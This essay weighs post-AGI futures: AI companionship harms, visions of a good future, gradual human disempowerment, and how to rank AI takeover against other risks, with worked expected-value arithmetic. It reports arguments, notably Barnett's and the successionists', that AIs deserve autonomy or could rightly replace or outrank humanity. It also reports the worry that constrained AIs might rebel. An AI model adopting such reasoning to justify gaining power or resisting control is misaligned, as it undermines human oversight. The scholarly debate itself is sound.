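People are not withdrawing from society on a large scale because of AI. A survey by Kirk and colleagues before their trial found that a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Four per cent is about two million people, though many of them may not be harmed. In the ChatGPT trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, when the researchers had asked for at least five. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using the service.

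The evidence points more towards harm to a minority, especially people who are already isolated or in crisis, though it does not yet show how often AI causes that harm. Flattery by AI may affect more people, since it influenced ordinary participants as well as vulnerable ones, but nobody has measured how long that influence lasts. Evidence from unemployment suggests that many more people could suffer if they lost their work to AI and nobody needed anything else from them.

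Teenagers may be the first to show signs of withdrawing from other people. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The participants in the trials of AI companionship described here were adults, most of whom had formed their friendships before such companions existed.

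## What counts as a loss when no good future is agreed

If people lived long, comfortable lives but no longer decided anything important, humanity might have lost very little or nearly everything, depending on what else it could have had. Suppose two people agree on every fact about how people would live in such a future, and both value it at 80 on some scale. If one thinks the best achievable future is worth 100 and the other thinks it is worth 10,000, the first would call this a loss of a fifth, while the second would call it a loss of over 99 per cent, and therefore an existential catastrophe.

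People argue less about whether extinction is a loss, because those who disagree about how to live usually still want somebody to be alive. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals on the EA Forum, suggests that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* makes much the same claim. Neither gives any data, but the claim is plausible, since a monk and a banker with very different ideals would both dread a plague. The survey also lists permanent disempowerment among the failures that are bad under nearly all value systems. That is less certain, because some people would accept disempowerment under the right conditions and a few would welcome it.

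### Four visions of a good future

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts most proposals into five overlapping groups:

- abundance that makes cooperation more attractive than conflict
- many ways of life existing side by side
- a waiting period before humanity commits itself to anything permanent
- a deal in which AIs leave humanity a limited share of the universe
- AIs that work out what people would want after more reflection

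The survey also covers futures in which humans keep making the decisions. It omits futures in which AIs succeed humanity, because people disagree so strongly about whether those are good. Most of the proposals describe an end state but not the dangerous period before it.

The heads of AI companies usually offer a vision of material abundance. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk talk about cured diseases, plentiful energy, better education and less work. The engineer Eric Drexler has a more developed version called "Paretopia". The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, summarises its main idea as the claim that AI could make everyone so much richer that most people should care more about reaching that abundance than about getting a larger share of it.

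This works only if people value extra resources less as they get more. Suppose a country holds half the world's resources and has a 60 per cent chance of winning the rest in a war, but would lose everything if defeated. If it values every unit equally, it expects to hold 60 per cent by fighting and 50 per cent by keeping the peace, so it fights. If it values the second half only a fifth as much as the first, the expected value of fighting is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 times the value of what it already has, so it keeps the peace. Abundance also can't give everyone high status, since only one person in ten can be in the richest tenth. A very rich population could still have no say in how it is governed.

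Robert Nozick proposed a framework for many utopias in the book where he introduced the experience machine. Each community would pursue its own idea of a good life, anyone could leave, and nobody could impose their utopia on others. People who favour this "meta-utopia" value freedom of choice and oppose domination, even by someone wise. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, concludes from a literature review that meta-utopia is arguably the closest thing to a consensus among writers on AI alignment, effective altruism and related subjects. These writers are a narrow group, but Ramsahoye thinks the idea could appeal both to libertarians, for its freedom, and to people on the left who value cultural diversity.

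Ramsahoye also describes how it could fail. One culture might spread, perhaps through AI-made propaganda, until it replaced the others. Communities might shut themselves off so that nobody could leave. If they also lost the ability to pass on their own traditions, every culture might stagnate, with no outsider to revive it. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of the article, points out that the defences conflict. For example, a filter that protects a community from manipulation can also keep its members from learning that life is better elsewhere. Some authority would have to guarantee the right to leave, and nobody could leave that authority.

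Supporters of human self-government want people to go on understanding, debating and deciding, with AI as a tool. They would build AI tutors and aids to thinking instead of autonomous agents. They think making decisions is part of living well and helps people find out what is right, so they would regard handing decisions to AIs as a loss even if the AIs were well aligned. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, defended the idea of AI as "just a tool" at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Kulveit and his co-authors' proposals to protect human influence are in the same spirit.

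Most of Carson's audience disagreed with him. The organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, had devoted the symposium to a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch. He thinks that if AI could carry it further and have experiences better than any human could imagine, people should let it. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly called future machines "mind children". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though this doesn't mean their employers share the view. Vox calls this view, known as successionism, increasingly influential, but expects most people to find it repugnant.

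### Four standards and three outcomes

Each vision rests on some view of what makes a future good. Four standards show the main disagreements. Three are about how much pleasure humans have, whether they get what they want, and whether they govern themselves. The fourth, impartial value, counts every mind that matters, including any AI minds, without favoring humans.

The three outcomes are a comfortable but disempowered humanity, a population that is entirely wireheaded, and the bleakest version of Bostrom's 2004 scenario, in which competition leaves a productive civilisation with no conscious beings.

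| Standard | Disempowerment in comfort | Mass wireheading | Competition that leaves no conscious beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pleasure | Little loss, if the comfort lasts | Possibly the best outcome, if people enjoy it and it lasts | Total loss |
| Human preferences | Depends on how much people want power | A loss by people's earlier wants, a success by their later ones | Total loss |
| Human self-government | A severe loss, even if nobody suffers | A severe loss, unless people can stop | Total loss |
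| Impartial value | Possibly excellent, if AIs flourish | Possibly a great loss, even if everyone is blissful | Total loss if only conscious beings matter; otherwise uncertain |

Wireheading gets a split verdict on human preferences because it changes what people want. Suppose a woman of 30 wants to write novels and see her friends. At 40, after a decade of stimulation, she wants only more stimulation, and she gets it. Her life now satisfies her later wants but not her earlier ones. The same could happen more slowly under comfortable disempowerment if an AI-made culture taught people not to want power. If satisfied wants were all that mattered, the easiest way to improve people's lives would be to make them easier to please. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry about the reverse case, in which developers build an AI with human-level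 moral status that cheerfully wants to sacrifice itself for them.

One remedy is to count only the wants people would keep if they knew more and had thought longer, but somebody has to work out what those are. If an AI does it, people may be unable to tell whether it has discovered those wants or replaced them with others.

Self-government can also mean either that people run their own lives or that citizens rule themselves. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines disempowerment through the ideas of "power over" and "power to". People in a comfortable society might have great power to travel, study and start clubs, while AIs had power over its laws and economy. Someone who mainly wants to run their own life might accept this, but someone who wants citizens to rule themselves would not. The table uses the second, stricter meaning.

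If value is impartial and simply adds up, even the universal bliss of mass wireheading can count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose ten billion wireheaded people each have a life worth 100, but the same resources could have supported a trillion digital minds with equally good lives. Humanity would then have achieved 1 per cent of the value that was possible. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes MacAskill's discomfort with a related implication, which is that the best future contains as many copies as possible of whichever digital mind scores highest on well-being. He has proposed "saturationism" instead, on which welfare stops adding value once there are enough similar lives. This would remove the case for endless copies, but it would not make mass wireheading a good future, because each additional person feeling the same pleasure would soon add little value.

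Faggella should agree with the defenders of humanity that a future with no conscious beings would be a loss. If consciousness is what makes AI a worthy successor, an unconscious economy that spread across the galaxy would be the worst possible successor. But some philosophers doubt that a being must be conscious to matter morally. 80,000 Hours describes arguments, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen is studying, that a being's freedom and wants could matter even if it experienced nothing. On that view, an economy of unconscious agents might have some value.

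Nobody knows how to test whether an AI is conscious, and a commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status* doubts that philosophers will solve the relevant problems before people need the answers. If humanity were replaced by machines that it wrongly believed to be conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

### The argument that a peaceful loss of power could be good

In January 2025, Kulveit posted a summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the EA Forum, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that such disempowerment could be good. He had made the argument three weeks earlier in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025). The essay distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but keep their rights and are not impoverished. Barnett is therefore defending relative,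 not absolute, disempowerment.

His argument has two main parts. The first is that people need not become worse off when their group loses power. He borrows Millidge's comparison with the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Many aristocrats prospered as their class declined, because industry created new wealth instead of just taking theirs. Most other people gained too. He expects humans to benefit in the same way by trading with AIs, even AIs with different goals.

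The other is that AIs might deserve a share of power. Parents let children grow up, pursue their own goals and sometimes become powerful. If an AI has the kind of mind that would entitle a human to this freedom, Barnett thinks it would be wrong to deny the AI that freedom only because it is not biological. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who must serve their parents, and whose makers rewrite their minds if they want anything else. Most readers would be horrified, but he thinks many AI researchers plan to treat AIs in much the same way. Schwitzgebel and Garza defend a similar principle, that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way.

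Barnett also argues on practical grounds that an AI that could earn money and own property would have something to lose by breaking the law, whereas one treated as a slave might have to rebel to get anything it wanted. He accepts that people should extend freedom to AIs cautiously and restrict those that prove dangerous.

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ian Turner asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could live on income from land, businesses and investments, as retired people do. Turner then asked whether AIs would earn higher returns than people and eventually own everything. This happens in the earlier illustration, in which people grow far richer while their share of wealth shrinks. Barnett could accept that result as long as the law continued to protect what people owned.

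Turner had already asked what "lawfully" would mean once humans had lost so much power. Barnett answered that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it. Turner was unconvinced and pointed out that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have made a law that kept humans out of their habitats. Most people support laws against theft partly because they could become victims themselves, but AIs might be able to keep such laws among themselves and exclude humans. Barnett's example would be more reassuring if removing protection from humans would also endanger the AIs' own.

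In a reply to Barnett, Lukas Finnveden questioned whether AIs would become rich at all. Like Tom, he argued that AIs, unlike the workers who overtook the aristocrats, would have nothing to save because they could be copied cheaply. Barnett thought AI wages might stay higher for a while, or indefinitely if regulations limited the number of AIs. If Finnveden is right, humans might keep their wealth, but the AIs would not get the independence that is supposed to make the change fair.

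Another commenter, Guillaume Corlouer, pointed out that intelligent AIs might have no conscious experience. Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious, and thinks having meaningful preferences may be enough for them to matter morally. Corlouer finds it less obvious that preferences matter without experience. If they don't, and AIs have no experience, people could give up power for the sake of beings that gain nothing from it.

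In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit makes a broader case against replacing humanity. He suspects that the idea of succession spreads partly because it comforts people who build a technology they know to be dangerous and lets them see themselves as heroes. This could explain the idea's popularity but would not show that it is false. His stronger objection is that supporters often defend a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then treat it as support for the succession likely to happen if nobody intervenes. A wiser humanity might choose to hand over power after long reflection, but companies that replaced people to save money would not be making that choice. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so bringing about succession now would probably require force or trickery.

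Barnett's peaceful scenario avoids some of these objections because humans survive and keep their rights. He shows that humans can lose power without a loss of value. To show that the change would be good, he would also need evidence that AIs can flourish and that human rights would last.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that people who cannot agree on a final goal aim for a viatopia, a temporary stage in which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around.

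MacAskill also defines viatopia numerically. He calls an outcome "best feasible" if it is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If a best feasible outcome is worth 100, the threshold is 50. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 5 has an expected value of 54 + 2 = 56, so it qualifies. A society certain to remain comfortable and powerless, with a value of 30, falls below the threshold.

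The definition does not remove the disagreement over standards, because someone who thinks comfort is worth 80 would say the powerless society qualifies too. But people who score futures differently might agree that certain things are useful. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for a whole society, including wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. He also wants society to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time.

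MacAskill rejects designing a utopia because many past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian, and he expects later generations to think the same of ours. The opposite approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and Kevin Kelly "protopianism". MacAskill sees much to like in it, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. People would have to make decisions such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first. Without some idea of where society should be going, they might choose quick benefits that prevented better futures.

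David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with a teenager only partly answers this. We know that education helps because millions of people have tried it, but no society has prepared for superintelligence. Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't cover concentrated power. MacAskill does include preventing autocracy among the ways to keep options open in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

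### Is keeping options open neutral?

People who believe they know how everyone should live have little reason to keep other options open, and asking them to wait means asking them to act as if they might be wrong. A religious believer may think God has settled the question, and a committed hedonist may see every year of debate as a year of lost pleasure.

Even people who are unsure which future is best may have reason not to wait. Suppose society could settle now for a future worth 100, or keep reflecting and have a 20 per cent chance of finding one worth 200, with the first still available if it doesn't. If nothing goes wrong, waiting is worth 120 on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a disaster destroys everything in the meantime, waiting is worth 108, still better than settling. If the chance is 20 per cent, it is worth only 96. Keeping options open is therefore wise only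 while the world is fairly safe, and making it safe may require permanent decisions about who controls AI.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also discusses the paradox that a permanent rule against permanent rules would break itself. Society could instead make the rule hard to change, as many countries do with their constitutions. But if it is too easy to change, a powerful group can repeal it, and if it is too hard, later generations may be unable to correct it. The survey still favors entrenching a framework that leaves many ways of life possible, because mistakes within it would be easier to undo. A reader of Forethought's newsletter version of MacAskill's essay went further and suggested that society should never settle on a final answer. That would turn a temporary arrangement into a permanent ideal, which the believer and the hedonist reject.

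The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that reflection would work. He told MacAskill that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI could make this worse. People also use moral opinions to gain status but rarely admit it. Dai thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. That requirement may be too strict, since countries with deep moral disagreements have still abolished slavery and extended the vote, though they needed political pressure and sometimes war as well as argument.

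Tristan Katz had a more practical complaint. He thinks people should delay superintelligence until they can make it safe, and fears that attractive visions of what comes afterwards will obscure the case for delay. Viatopia is compatible with delay, but MacAskill does not say in his essay how long a delay he wants.

### Could markets do the job?

A commenter named Simon suggested that well-run markets might already be the best route to viatopia, because nobody has to decide in advance what the best future is. Governments would prevent monopolies and tax companies for harming outsiders, such as through pollution, and people's choices about what to buy would shape the future. At first he relied on two theorems of economics, which he took to show that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

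The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the two welfare theorems show something weaker. Under the first, a market in certain conditions reaches a point where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. If one person has 99 loaves, another has 1, and both want more, the division meets this test, since feeding the second means taking from the first. Under the second, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a very good one, if a government redistributes wealth first, but the good outcome may be due mostly to the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential and said that existing institutions might be able to handle it as the economy grew.

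Markets also favor some standards of value over others. They respond to what customers want now, in proportion to how much money those customers have. They would supply wireheading if enough people paid for it, and would not respond to the wants of an AI that owned nothing. Simon's taxes and transfers would also need a government that still had a reason to serve people.

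## How to rank the risks without an agreed good future

People who disagree about what makes a future good still have to decide which dangers to work on first. A common method is to rank dangers by expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how much humanity would lose from it. Two people can agree on every probability and still rank the dangers differently, because the size of a loss depends on what they value.

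### The same risks in a different order

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, a 20 per cent chance that people end up comfortable but permanently disempowered, and a 5 per cent chance of mass wireheading. A hedonist would see no loss in mass wireheading and a moderate loss in disempowerment, since life might be less enjoyable than in the best alternatives. Someone who values self-government would consider both outcomes nearly as bad as a takeover.

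| Outcome | Probability | Loss if self-government matters | Expected loss if self-government matters | Loss for a hedonist | Expected loss for a hedonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10 per cent | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Comfortable disempowerment | 20 per cent | 80 | 16 | 30 | 6 |
| Mass wireheading | 5 per cent | 90 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Disempowerment is the largest risk for the person who values self-government, and takeover is the largest for the hedonist. Disempowerment is twice as likely as takeover in this example, so it ranks first for anyone who rates the loss from disempowerment above 50.

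Disagreements about probability can matter even more. If disempowerment were ten times less likely than takeover, as Tom guessed in a similar comparison, its probability would be 1 per cent. Its expected loss would then be 0.8 for the person who values self-government and 0.3 for the hedonist, so both would rank takeover as a much larger risk.

Expected loss measures how big a problem is, but people also need to know how much their work would reduce it. Suppose a year's work by one research team removes 2 per cent of the takeover risk, lowering it from 10 to 9.8 per cent. This cuts expected loss by 0.2 points. If the same work removes only 0.5 per cent of the disempowerment risk, it cuts expected loss by 0.08 points for the person who values self-government and 0.03 for the hedonist. Both should then work on takeover first.

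The person who values self-government ranks disempowerment first only if the team can remove more than 1.25 per cent of that risk (0.2 ÷ 16). For the hedonist, the threshold is about 3.3 per cent (0.2 ÷ 6). The two therefore disagree about what to do only if the share the team can remove lies between these thresholds. Nobody has measured that share, but Kulveit and his co-authors admit that no one has a concrete plan for stopping disempowerment, which suggests that it is low for now.

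The best choice also changes as more people work on a problem, because they usually do the easiest work first. If each team removes 2 per cent of the remaining takeover risk, the person who values self-government would judge that the next team does more good on disempowerment once 46 teams have worked on takeover. The hedonist would switch after 94 teams. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many other AI risks. Those risks may therefore still have easy work left, if anyone can find a way to start.

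### The arithmetic of better futures

A ranking of catastrophes can also miss the value of improving a future that is already fairly good. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill separates "surviving" (avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) from "flourishing" (how good the future will be if humanity survives). He measures flourishing as a share of the best feasible future, the standard he also uses to define viatopia. The expected value of the future is then the chance of surviving multiplied by flourishing.

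MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is worth 10 per cent of the best possible one, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is then 8 per cent. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent. Raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would have the same effect, because 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise the expected value to 80 per cent.

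The comparison depends heavily on the starting numbers. The first row below adds a more optimistic view of flourishing to three of MacAskill's examples.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from making the future the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 18 points | 8 points |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 2 points | 72 points |
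| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |

The optimistic row suits someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous Earth would be close to the best possible future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) accepts that this is intuitive, since few people would trade such a world for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. But it argues that setting an upper limit on value has odd consequences, such as making the amount of good people could do today depend on how many happy aliens live elsewhere.

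Work to prevent futures without a ruler, such as gradual disempowerment, could count as improving either survival or flourishing, depending on how bad a person thinks the result would be. MacAskill mentions permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. However, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to his essays, counts a future as a failure only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By that definition, a comfortable but powerless society worth 5 per cent as much as the best future has survived without flourishing much.

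The supplement also argues that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and the future is worth 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world has a 95 per cent chance of being badly run, so the saved future is worth only 1.9 per cent of the best on average, about a fifth of the 10 per cent average.

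All these calculations also assume that the future is good overall. If it were likely to contain more suffering than happiness, helping humanity survive would make things worse. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that future people may be so unlike us that we should expect their world to be neutral on average. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, answered that they had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

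### Whether anyone can improve the future

MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that it is unclear how tractable this work is. For this reason, he is not confident that improving the future should take priority over survival, and claims only that the two have similar priority.

People already want to survive, and might pay a great deal to do so once they understood the danger. Forethought calculates, from the values the US government uses for safety decisions, that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Far fewer people care how humanity will use distant star systems, so work on that question is neglected, but it is also harder to win support for. A single foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, whereas rules on AI rights or the ownership of space may need international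 agreement. Work on such rules may also take years to produce results, so it looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

The supplement estimates that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than improving survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. It puts the scale of the problem at 1.9 to 9,801 times that of survival. At the extremes of all three ranges, a unit of effort spent on improving the future could do between a fifth and about 98,000 times as much good as one spent on survival. These ranges are too wide to settle which should rank higher, but they do give people a reason to investigate. The supplement notes that research on AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, before researchers found useful projects and founded organisations to pursue them.

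### What researchers thought likely

The most detailed survey of specific scenarios is now mainly of historical interest. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report that they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these had happened:

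- one hostile superintelligence had quickly taken over the world
- several influence-seeking AIs had caused a sudden collapse, as in Christiano's "bang"
- AIs had pursued easily measured goals until people lost some of their influence for good, as in his "whimper"
- AI had made a war between humans much worse
- somebody had deliberately misused AI
- something else had happened

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "something else" it was 20 per cent. Despite these similar medians, the researchers disagreed strongly. Almost two-thirds gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less, yet each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one researcher. Their confidence in their answers was also low, typically 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

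About 69 per cent of the researchers said they had become less worried about a single superintelligence since entering the field. They may have come to think a takeover less likely, or they may only have come to expect another disaster first. The typical researcher still gave 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which AIs themselves pursue the wrong goals.

The survey is of little help in deciding which risks to tackle first. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, but not how bad it would be or how easily people could prevent it. The scenarios could also overlap, and Clarke and his colleagues advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey predates *Gradual Disempowerment* by more than four years, and the option closest to that paper's scenario was the "whimper", which requires AIs to pursue the wrong goals.

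Later surveys have not filled this gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and noted that there was still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. In a larger survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about human extinction. One participant, Tim van Erven, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still worth knowing whether researchers were worried. An overall estimate of extinction risk may be useful, but it cannot help anyone choose between preventing a takeover and preventing a slow loss of influence.

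In March 2025, the EA Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether extra effort should go into preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. Some participants in the discussion thread questioned the choice itself because a lot of work does both. One argued that preventing an AI takeover mostly improves the future, since the AIs would carry on some kind of civilisation even if every human died.

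### Where 80,000 Hours places them

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. In June 2025, it announced in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that it had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list and placed gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities", which it considers more speculative.

The current 80,000 Hours list puts power-seeking AI first, people who use AI to seize power second, and pandemics third. A group of emerging challenges that includes gradual disempowerment comes next. War between great powers follows, although it could kill billions and the rivalry behind it speeds up arms races.

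Several doubts help explain why gradual disempowerment ranks below AI takeover and power grabs. The group's profile, *Gradual Disempowerment*, mentions that capable AI might solve the problem, that an existential catastrophe may be very unlikely unless AIs scheme against people, that there may be no good solutions, and that the outcome might be nearly as good as the alternatives. The first two doubts lower the probability in a calculation like the one above, the third lowers the tractability, and the fourth lowers the loss. Someone who rejects only the fourth might still rank the problem below the other two.

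The boundary between these entries is also uncertain. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* calls the profile an interim overview and says that nobody understands well how much of the danger comes from deliberate power grabs and how much from gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse.

80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong in some ways, and explains how other assumptions would change it. Factory farming and global health would rank higher for people who doubted that AI would soon transform the world, gave no special weight to future generations or existential risks, and preferred problems with proven solutions. If they also thought that animals did not matter, global health might come first. But moral disagreement does not always change what people should do, since someone who cared only about people alive today and expected transformative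 AI by 2030 would plausibly still put AI and pandemics at the top.

### Starting with what everyone condemns

One way to rank the risks without agreeing on a good future is to start with outcomes that are bad by every standard, such as extinction with no successors or a competitive economy with no conscious beings. Bostrom proposed a similar rule, "Maxipok", under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

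Maxipok can go wrong when preventing an agreed disaster makes everything else worse. In an example from Forethought, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If an ordinary future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without this government and 95 with it, yet the government is still the better choice under Maxipok.

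A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that most lasting changes that lead away from the best futures would make the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to avoid them. This narrows the problem but does not address smaller permanent losses, like the one in Forethought's example.

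People who agree that an AI takeover would be terrible may also disagree about whether a particular trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under one government lowers the chance of a takeover from 10 to 9 per cent but raises the chance of comfortable disempowerment from 20 to 22 per cent. With the losses in the earlier table, the hedonist gains 1 point and loses 0.6, and so favours the plan, while the person who values self-government gains 1 and loses 1.6, and so opposes it.

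### Preferring steps that people can undo

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill century in a decade navigating intelligence explosion*, MacAskill said he has no idea what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AIs would look like. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid permanent decisions. Forethought suggests that major treaties on AI rights or space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that nobody should claim resources in space for now. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) lists related measures, such as slowing AI's rapid self-improvement.

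Temporary agreements can fail because everyone knows when they will end. If a treaty limiting military AI expires in five years, each country has a reason to prepare for when the limits end, and its rivals may see the preparations as a threat. A permanent treaty might be safer, even though it is harder to correct.

Testing whether each decision is reversible on its own also works badly against gradual disempowerment. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire accountants again, so the decision looks reversible. But if 100 such decisions each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being permanent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. The danger is greater if the decisions reinforce one another, as they might if a country automated its accountants, auditors and tax inspectors and lost the skills of all three. People would need to check whether they could reverse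 the whole series.

### Giving each moral view a share

People who are unsure which standard is right could average the losses. If the two standards in the earlier table have equal weight, the average loss from comfortable disempowerment is 55. Its expected loss is then 11, slightly more than the 10 for takeover.

However, this assumes that 100 points mean the same thing on both standards. A hedonist might say ten times as much is at stake, because the best future could contain an immense amount of pleasure. Multiplying all the hedonist's losses by ten before averaging gives takeover an expected loss of 55 and disempowerment 38, so the order changes even though nobody has changed their mind about which outcome is worse.

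Forethought describes several ways to put moral views on one scale. One assumes that the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is equally large under every view. Another assumes that one ordinary difference, such as whether somebody stubs a toe, matters equally under every view. Philosophers have not agreed on a method, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. Some methods let extreme views dominate. For example, a view with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right would outweigh all the others if the stakes under it were a million times higher.

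A simpler method avoids these comparisons by giving each view a share of the money or staff and letting its supporters decide how to use it. If one team could remove 2 per cent of either risk, the person who values self-government would work on disempowerment and the hedonist on takeover. But supporters of different views might work against each other. The hedonist could pay for better pleasure machines while the other person paid for a campaign to ban them. Both would do better if they agreed to spend that money on a danger that worried them both.

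Brobin describes such bargains as moral trade, in which people with different values each do something the other thinks is good. He adds that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats a major problem, because a group could threaten to do something another group finds terrible unless it gets its way. Dividing resources can also leave every project too small. If a treaty had only half the inspectors it needs, for example, they might miss so many violations that no country would trust it.

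Even people with the same values should not all choose the same work. 80,000 Hours points out that each extra person on a problem usually achieves less than the one before. It also thinks someone might do 100 times as much good in a job that suits them better. An expert on constitutions might therefore do more good by protecting elections from AI than by studying the inner workings of language models, even if AI takeover is the larger risk.

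### Work that serves several views

Some measures would help whichever standard is right. Safeguards that stop a president or company from taking personal control of AI protect self-government, and a hedonist should want them too, because a ruler might have no interest in keeping people happy. Tests that reveal an AI's "secret loyalties", as 80,000 Hours calls them, would make coups harder, and similar tests might expose AIs with dangerous goals of their own.

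People who care about self-government have reason to keep humans able to run essential services. A hedonist has some reason to want this too, because the machines that provide comfort could fail. Paying people to do work that machines could do more cheaply is harder to justify to a hedonist, unless the work makes them happier. Slowing AI down would give people more time to prevent both takeover and disempowerment, but it would delay medicines that patients need now.

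A measure that reduces several risks can be worse than one that reduces a single risk by more. Suppose a broad measure removes 1 per cent of both the takeover risk and the disempowerment risk, while a narrow one removes 2 per cent of the takeover risk alone. With the numbers in the earlier table, the narrow measure saves 0.2 points for both people. The broad measure saves 0.26 points for the person who values self-government, so it is better for them, but it saves only 0.16 points for the hedonist, for whom the narrow measure is better.

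People may find it easier to agree on research into which risks can be reduced. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a research team could remove 5 per cent of the disempowerment risk instead of 0.5 per cent, and that one team could find out for certain. If the answer were yes, every later team that moved from takeover to disempowerment would save an extra 0.6 points for the person who values self-government and 0.1 for the hedonist. Allowing for the nine in ten chance that the answer is no, and ignoring diminishing returns, the person who values self-government would find the investigation worth one team's work if at least four later teams could use the answer, and the hedonist would if at least 20 could.
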